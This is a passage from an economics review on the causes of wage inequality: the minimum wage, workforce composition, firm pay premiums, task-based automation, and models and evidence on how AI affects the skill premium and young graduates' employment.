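Autor, Katz and Kearney replied by splitting this gap at the median, which put 2.6 of the 7.4 log points in the bottom half of the distribution and 4.8 in the top half. A lower minimum wage can plausibly cut the pay of a kitchen porter, but it should hardly affect how much more a surgeon earns than a typical office worker. Most of the relationship therefore cannot be causal. They suggest that the same labour market conditions that widened inequality may also have made Congress less willing to raise the minimum wage.

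The reply to Card and DiNardo is convincing for the top half of the wage distribution, where most of the growth in inequality took place, but much less so for the bottom half. Controlling for a time trend, unemployment and the supply of graduates reduces the widening above the median associated with a 10-log-point fall in the real minimum wage from 4.8 to 1.0 log points. Below the median, the estimate barely falls, to 2.3 log points. The federal minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990. If inflation cut its real value by 30 log points, the estimate for the bottom half implies that this widened the gap between the median and the 10th percentile by about 7 log points.

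A falling minimum wage could explain why the lowest-paid workers lost ground in the 1980s and then stopped losing it. It explains the college premium less well. Autor, Katz and Kearney found that the minimum wage affected the premium among young workers but had no clear effect among older ones.

Thomas Lemieux raised a different objection in 2006. Wages vary more among graduates than among people with less schooling, and more among experienced workers than among beginners. As the workforce becomes older and better educated, measured within-group inequality rises even if no group's pay changes. Suppose the variance of log wages is 0.15 in one group and 0.30 in another. If the more unequal group grows from 20 to 35 per cent of the workforce, average within-group variance rises from 0.18 to about 0.20. Lemieux calculated that such shifts in the workforce caused most of the growth in within-group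 inequality between 1973 and 2003, and all of it after 1988.

To test this, Autor, Katz and Kearney used a method that Lemieux had helped to develop. For example, they reweighted the people in the 2005 wage data so that the sample matched the 1973 workforce in age and education. Comparing the reweighted distribution with the actual one shows how much of the change in wages came from changes in the workforce's age and education, and how much from changes in pay for workers of the same age and education.

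Lemieux's total was roughly right, but it combines opposite changes in the two halves of the wage distribution. Between 1989 and 2005, within-group inequality among men rose by 4.0 log points in the top half and fell by 1.3 in the bottom half. If the workforce had not grown older and more educated, at least 65 per cent of the rise in the top half would have remained, and inequality in the bottom half would have fallen by between 3.5 and 7.1 log points. The changing workforce can account for all of the small net increase only because the fall in the bottom half offsets the rise in the top half.

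The method assumes that a large increase in the number of graduates does not affect what graduates earn. This contradicts the supply-and-demand model in the rest of the same study, as the study acknowledges. It adopts the assumption because Lemieux's argument uses it, so the result answers him well but does not reliably measure how much the changing workforce mattered.

Inequality in the top half of the wage distribution would have grown for 25 years even without the minimum wage and a changing workforce. Growing demand for skill can explain this, but so can other forces that raise high pay, and splitting the distribution at the median does not distinguish between them.

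### Pay that depends on the employer

All versions of the production function so far assume competition, under which an accountant would earn the same wage for the same work at every firm.

In a 2019 study of American earnings records from 1978 to 2013, Jae Song and co-authors found that about two thirds of the growth in earnings inequality came from average pay at different firms moving further apart, and one third from growing inequality within firms. By itself, this does not contradict a competitive model, because firms might have hired increasingly different workers.

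The study separated the two possibilities by following people who changed jobs. If workers typically get a raise when they join a firm and take a cut when they leave it, that firm pays a premium. The calculation estimates an earning level that each worker carries from job to job, and a premium that each firm pays to everyone who works there. Firm premiums were substantial, but the differences between them did not grow over time. Average pay diverged between firms because high earners increasingly worked for firms with high premiums, and increasingly worked alongside one another. These two changes contributed about equally.

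Suppose engineers usually earn $40 an hour and cleaners $20, but one firm pays everybody $5 above the usual rate and another pays $5 below it. If each firm employs half the engineers and half the cleaners, average pay is still $40 for engineers and $20 for cleaners. If the first firm then hires all the engineers and the second all the cleaners, engineers earn $45 and cleaners $15. The gap grows from $20 to $30, although technology, the usual rates and the $5 differences have not changed. An economist using the two-type model would infer that demand for engineers had risen.

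John Haltiwanger, Henry Hyatt and James Spletzer found that industry explained much of this divergence between firms. Most of the growth in American earnings inequality between 1996 and 2018 was between industries, and about a tenth of industries accounted for nearly all of this between-industry growth. These were mainly high-paying technology industries and low-paying ones such as retail. The finding is consistent with the evidence that demand for graduates grew within industries, which concerns the mix of workers rather than their pay. Outsourcing could contribute to both. When a software company hands its cleaning to a contractor, its remaining staff are more educated on average, and its former cleaners now work in a low-paying industry.

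Firm premiums did not become more unequal, so growing demand for skill could still have caused much of the increase in inequality by raising the part of pay that workers keep when they change jobs. Some measured premiums may also be errors, since few people move between any two firms, and others may compensate for unpleasant conditions. But part of the increase came from high earners moving to high-paying firms. That effect depends on real premiums, which should not exist under the competitive model. The Norwegian finding that wages rose by less than productivity also suggests that employers have some power over pay.

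### Machines that take over tasks

In the two-type model, a technology can make skilled or unskilled workers more productive, but the model does not explicitly represent machines taking over workers' work. Task models treat production as a set of many tasks. Skill is the ability to perform them, and firms assign each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply.

Acemoglu and Autor use three groups of workers, with low, medium and high skill. They arrange tasks from simple to complex, and the advantage of more skilled workers increases with complexity. Less skilled workers therefore perform the simplest tasks, medium-skilled workers those in the middle and highly skilled workers the rest. In the simplest version, firms spend the same amount on every task, so a group's share of income equals its share of tasks:

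**wage of a group = share of tasks × output / number of workers in the group**

A new machine reduces the task share of the workers it replaces, which lowers their wage, but it also raises output, which raises everyone's wage. A group's wage falls overall if its task share shrinks by a larger proportion than output grows.

The table gives an invented example in which machines take over 8 per cent of all tasks, all from the middle group, and output rises by 10 per cent. The middle group's lower pay then makes it cheaper for a few tasks that the other groups used to do, so firms reassign those tasks to it. The example ignores any further gain in output from this reassignment.

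| | Task share before | Share after machines arrive | Wage change | Share after reassignment | Wage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 30% | 30% | +10% | 29% | +6.3% |
| Medium skill | 40% | 32% | −12% | 34% | −6.5% |
| High skill | 30% | 30% | +10% | 29% | +6.3% |
| Machines | 0% | 8% | | 8% | |

This single change raises the average wage by about 1 per cent but lowers the real wage of the middle group. Wages also polarise, because the middle group loses ground to both of the others. Labour's share of income falls, whereas the original Krusell estimates wrongly predicted a rise.

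Reassigning medium-skilled workers to other tasks can spread the loss unevenly. If they are better suited to simple tasks than to complex ones, they compete mainly with less skilled workers, whose pay then falls relative to that of highly skilled workers. If they are better suited to complex tasks, highly skilled workers bear more of the loss.

Machines that barely save money are the most likely to lower wages. If a machine performs a task at almost the same cost as a worker, output hardly grows, so little offsets the worker's loss. A much better machine makes everyone's remaining work more valuable. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the effect on pay also depends on which part of a job the machine does. Pay may rise if the machine does the simple part, because the remaining job needs more expertise, but it tends to fall if the machine does the expert part, because more people can do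 the rest.

### How much automation explains

Acemoglu and Restrepo ran the best-known test of this theory in a 2022 study of American wages between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and country of birth, and asked which groups had lost tasks to machines.

Nobody records lost tasks directly, so they built the measure in two steps. They first looked for industries where labour's share of income had fallen, treating the fall as a sign that machines had taken over work. They then assigned the losses to the groups that had been doing routine jobs in those industries in 1980. A group with many members on car assembly lines would score high, and one concentrated in nursing would score low. Their basic equation has this form:

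**change in log wage = gain common to all groups − (effect × tasks lost) + controls**

One study finds that between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the wage structure were associated with relative wage losses among groups that specialised in routine work in automating industries. It also estimates that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high school diploma by nearly 9 per cent.

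The range of 50 to 70 per cent applies only to wage differences between the 500 groups. It excludes the spread of wages within each group, which is large, so it is not automation's share of all the growth in inequality.

I expect the measure of lost tasks to attract the most criticism, because it uses labour's share, which is partly made up of wages. If a union collapses and a factory cuts pay without installing any machines, labour's share falls in that industry, and so do its workers' wages. The regression could then attribute to automation a fall in wages caused by lost bargaining power. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the relationship survived controls for declining unions and for firms' market power. They also showed that labour's share had fallen more in industries that adopted more robots and specialised software. These checks make it unlikely that the whole relationship is spurious,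 but they are less able to rule out some overlap between automation and lost bargaining power, since a firm may find it easier to automate once the union has gone.

The estimate of how far real wages fell is less certain than the comparison between groups. A regression across groups can show that assembly workers did worse than nurses, but it can't measure any gain that both groups shared, because that gain is part of the common term. Estimating whether assembly workers ended up poorer requires the full model, including its assumptions about how much automation raised output and how workers moved to new tasks. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most such models compare the economy before and after a change. These models leave out the unemployment and failed job searches in between, so they may miss some of the harm to workers who lose their jobs.

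Task models are also more flexible than the two-type model, which makes them easier to fit to almost any pattern of wages. Without outside evidence on which tasks machines have taken over, task shares would be as much of a residual as A_H/A_L. The case for task models therefore depends on the job descriptions and the data on robots.

The older model survives as a special case. With only two groups of workers, the task model gives:

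ln(w_H/w_L) = ln(skilled task share / unskilled task share) − ln(H/L)

If the task shares are fixed, this is the two-type equation with an elasticity of 1 and the ratio of task shares in place of λ/(1−λ). Economists had already called a rise in λ extensive skill-biased technical change, and the task model explains what causes it. When the relative supply of graduates rises, firms give them some tasks that other workers used to do. The premium then falls by less than one per cent for each one per cent rise in relative supply, so the measured elasticity is above 1, consistent with most estimates. The supply of graduates still affects the premium, so the race between education and technology still takes place.

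These task models also assume that workers of the same type earn the same wage at every firm. They can explain why machines lowered the pay of assembly workers or clerks, but not why similar clerks earn different amounts at different firms.

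## What these models say about AI

The machines in the earlier estimates were mostly used for work previously done by people without degrees, such as clerks and assembly workers. Chatbots can write reports, draft contracts and program computers, which employers have usually paid graduates to do. Changing one exponent in the Krusell function is enough to represent this reversal.

### AI in the nested production function

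Let Z be the stock of AI capital, meaning the computers and software that run AI, and put it where equipment stood:

X = [κZ^ρ + (1−κ)(A_H H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Unskilled labour and buildings enter as before, but s is now AI's share of all payments to AI and skilled labour. One per cent more AI capital changes the skill premium by (θ−ρ)s per cent, so AI lowers the premium if ρ exceeds θ. With θ at 0.401, this happens if the elasticity of substitution between AI and skilled labour, 1/(1−ρ), exceeds 1/(1−0.401), or 1.67. If the elasticity is lower, AI raises the premium.

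The premium can fall while graduates' pay rises. Let q be the composite's share of all payments to the composite and unskilled labour. One per cent more AI capital changes the skilled wage by s[(θ−ρ) + (1−α−θ)q] per cent. The last part, (1−α−θ)q, is a gain that unskilled workers receive too, because output grows. The skilled wage falls in absolute terms only if:

**ρ > θ + (1−α−θ)q**

With the published exponents and q at 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.69, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 3.2. The table shows the percentage changes from 10 per cent more AI capital when s is 0.3 and all other inputs stay fixed.

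| Elasticity between AI and skilled labour | Premium | Unskilled wage | Skilled wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | +2.7 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| 1.67 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 5 | −1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Infinite | −1.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

If firms also put up enough buildings to keep the return on them constant, the skilled wage falls only at elasticities above about 4.2. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an economy with one kind of labour. When other capital receives a third of income and enters in Cobb-Douglas form, AI lowers the wage only if its elasticity of substitution with labour exceeds 3.

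The threshold of 1.67 depends on an estimate of θ whose published standard error is consistent with a threshold anywhere from about 0.9 to 7. Taniguchi and Yamada's estimate would put the threshold at 8.9, so even a machine that replaced graduates quite easily would raise their relative pay. Ohanian and colleagues estimate the elasticity between equipment and skilled labour at 0.72 to 0.76 for the years up to 2019. That is far below 1.67, but it reflects equipment such as lorries and office computers much more than AI.

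### Models that assume AI replaces skilled work

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024) use a production function with three kinds of capital. One composite combines industrial robots with low-skill labour, and another combines AI with high-skill labour. A further CES function combines the two composites, and traditional machines enter in Cobb-Douglas form. The exponent γ governs substitution between the two composites and corresponds to θ in the Krusell function. The exponent φ governs substitution between AI and high-skill workers and corresponds to ρ. Bloom and colleagues prove that more AI lowers the skill premium if φ exceeds γ and raises it if φ is smaller.

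That condition follows from the model, but Bloom and colleagues assume that the real economy meets it. They set γ at 1/3, an elasticity of 1.5, based on earlier estimates. They set φ at 1/2, an elasticity of 2, so that AI replaces high-skill workers less easily than robots replace low-skill ones, but they did not estimate this value from data on AI.

In the simulation, the high-skill wage is 2.00 times the low-skill wage without AI, 1.70 times when the AI stock is worth half as much as the stock of robots, and 1.52 times when it is worth twice as much. The high-skill wage also falls in absolute terms. The simulation does not show how large the effect would be in practice, because its parameters imply an implausibly high return on AI. The robots are worth only $17.3 billion, so $8.65 billion of AI is enough to cut the wage ratio by 15 per cent. AI would then earn 64 cents for every dollar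 paid to high-skill workers. If the 58.4 million high-skill workers earned $50,000 each, AI would earn about $1.9 trillion a year, more than 200 times its own value.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume the reversal in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*. In their model, traditional capital raises the wage of cognitive workers relative to manual workers, and AI lowers it. They support this assumption by citing Bloom and colleagues, whose result depends on the same kind of assumption, and a study of AI innovation in European regions. The assumption concerns only relative wages, so AI can still raise cognitive workers' pay, as it does at an elasticity of 2.5 in the table.

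Growiec and colleagues derive a tax policy for a government that wants to redistribute income but cannot observe whether a worker is cognitive or manual. Better-paid cognitive workers could work fewer hours and pass for manual workers, and a wider wage gap makes this more tempting. The best policy is therefore to tax traditional capital, which widens the gap, and to subsidise AI, which narrows it. If manual workers instead have a reason to pass for cognitive workers, the policy reverses and the government should tax AI. Growiec and colleagues describe this as the point at which cognitive workers consider moving to manual jobs, although workers in the formal model cannot change type.

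### Experiments with novices and experts

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem in reply to an email from a fictional boss. A randomly chosen group could use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without the chatbot, people who had completed at least half of a degree scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. With it, both groups did better and the gap was 0.139, about three quarters smaller. When the participants then had to explain the problem without the chatbot, the gap among those who had used it was 0.200.

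Most other experiments compare novices with experts in the same job. Cruces and colleagues report that an AI assistant raised the output of 5,172 customer-support agents by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 to 34 per cent among novices. But they also cite data on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers, and an experiment in Kenya in which AI advice helped strong entrepreneurs and hurt weak ones. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, over 70 per cent of the experiments use simple tasks. Novices tend to gain most on these tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed.

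In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions a popular reading of this research, that AI is "the great equalizer". One difficulty is that the experiments measure how much more a person produces with a chatbot, while ρ depends on how many graduates firms would employ if AI became cheaper. If AI lets a paralegal do a lawyer's work, it is more natural to model this as a higher elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. That would weaken the effect of supply on the premium, and with graduates still scarce it could narrow the wage gap even if AI replaced nobody.

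AI's effect on inequality can also change direction as AI improves. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that in many cases inequality falls at first and then rises. The outcome depends on whether people who are good at one task are also good at others, and on how their skills compare with the machine's.

Suppose the value of a report equals the quality of its writing multiplied by the quality of its judgement. Ana scores 8 for writing and 2 for judgement, and Ben scores 2 for writing and 4 for judgement, so her reports are worth 16 and his are worth 8. An AI that writes at level 4 raises the value of Ben's reports to 16, the same as Ana's. One that writes at level 8 raises his to 32 and leaves hers at 16. An experiment with the weaker AI would correctly show that it made their reports equally valuable, but the result would be a poor guide to the stronger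 one's effect.

### Young workers and graduates since 2022

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations.

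Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people but did not lay off more of them, and base pay did not diverge. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they used it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these facts as descriptive, and two of their checks support that caution. First, exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Second, in their main regression, employment of young workers grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3. Demand for young graduates may have weakened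 for reasons unrelated to AI, or it may have weakened because AI does graduates' work. They also found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence against an explanation based on education alone.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. Workers who used chatbots saw no change in earnings or hours relative to others, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2 per cent.

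This is the best evidence against attributing the early decline to AI, but its data end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. It also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss losses common to both, for instance if firms without chatbots lost business to firms that had them.

American data show little sign of a collapse in the job market for recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a news report on the New York Fed's latest figures, puts recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.2 per cent, down from the previous update, but 42.5 per cent of those in work had jobs that do not usually require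 a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to enter.

These figures are compatible with the payroll data. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss in exposed ones, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only 1.9 per cent lower. Young people who cannot find work as programmers may take other jobs, in which case they would not count as unemployed.

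Remote work is a rival explanation. The Daily Upside reports that New York Fed researchers attribute 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, because managers find it hard to train new staff at a distance. In the payroll data, however, controlling for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

The college premium itself fell by 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026. The nested model gives a rough idea of how much AI it would take to cause such a fall. If AI capital grows from nothing and hours and workers' efficiency stay fixed:

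**change in log premium = −((ρ−θ)/ρ) × ln(1 + payments to AI / skilled wage bill)**

For this mechanism to explain the whole fall, firms would have to spend about $9 on AI for every $100 they pay graduates, even if AI were a perfect substitute for graduates. At an elasticity of substitution of 2.5, they would have to spend about $17. Firms probably do not yet spend that much on AI that does graduates' work, so the mechanism is unlikely to be the full explanation.

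### Is education still the right way to divide workers?

If AI mainly replaces beginners, much of its effect on wages may not show up in the college premium. Suppose young graduates earn a fifth of all graduate pay. If their wages fall by 10 per cent and older graduates' wages rise by 2.5 per cent, the average graduate wage and the premium stay the same, even though the gap between young and older graduates has widened.

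Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks and complements knowledge they pick up on the job. A suitable production function would divide graduates by experience, as Card and Lemieux did, and let AI substitute more easily for younger graduates than for older ones. Age, like education, is a practical way to group workers because it doesn't respond to this year's wages.

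*Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers increased inequality between people with different levels of education but reduced it between people with different levels of cognitive ability. A technology can therefore help weaker performers and still raise the college premium, which is another reason not to infer the premium's future from experiments on novices.

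Occupation is closer to what machines actually do. Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, used official job descriptions to work out which tools people used in 327 American occupations, and divided the national stock of equipment among those occupations for each year from 1984 to 2015. They then estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for each of nine broad groups:

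ln(capital / labour) = constant + trend + elasticity × ln(wage / cost of capital)

Wages may respond to changes in a firm's equipment, so these estimates use birth rates from 16 years earlier to help predict the supply of workers. For two groups where that method worked poorly, they use export demand in other occupations instead. The elasticity averaged 0.81 in high-skill occupations and 1.5 in middle- and low-skill ones. As in the national estimates, the trend is assumed.

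Differences in elasticity between occupations matter a great deal. In the full model, cheaper and better equipment moved 2.9 per cent of workers between broad occupational groups, compared with 3.0 per cent in the data. When all occupations had the same elasticity, equipment explained only 17 per cent of the movement. In the full model, equipment also accounted for about half of the rise in the college premium.

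In one model, cheaper equipment has two opposing effects on employment in an occupation. Employers use more equipment per worker, so they need fewer workers for the same output, but that output also becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it. The estimated elasticity of demand for the output is 1.34. Employment grows in occupations where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1.34, as for managers and professionals, and shrinks where it is above 1.34, as for machine operators and office staff. If AI raised the elasticity of substitution for professionals above 1.34, cheaper capital would start to reduce demand for them. The estimates end in 2015, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

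A drawback of dividing workers by occupation is that people change occupations when pay changes. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupations since chatbots arrived, often moving into office and computer-support jobs. AI then partly determines the supply of workers to an occupation, so a model has to explain that supply as well as wages.

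### Substitution when firms reorganise work

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that Caunedo's approach treats substitution as a fixed property of technology, when it also depends on how firms organise work. A law firm could use AI to replace junior staff, or let juniors use it to take on cases that once needed a partner. Jobs also change. Bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers, and radiologists from reading films to planning treatment. A production function that uses radiologists' hours from before and after such a change counts two different jobs as the same kind of labour.

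The Danish survey shows this kind of change at an early stage. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 per cent of chatbot users took on new tasks, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Some of these tasks, such as checking what AI had written, did not exist before. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other work.

The objection is much more serious for forecasts about AI than for estimates about the past. An elasticity fitted to decades of data includes the effects of any reorganisation in that period, but firms have had only a few years to reorganise around AI. An elasticity measured in offices that gave chatbots to their existing staff in 2024 could be far too low for a firm that later designs its work around AI and hires half as many junior staff.
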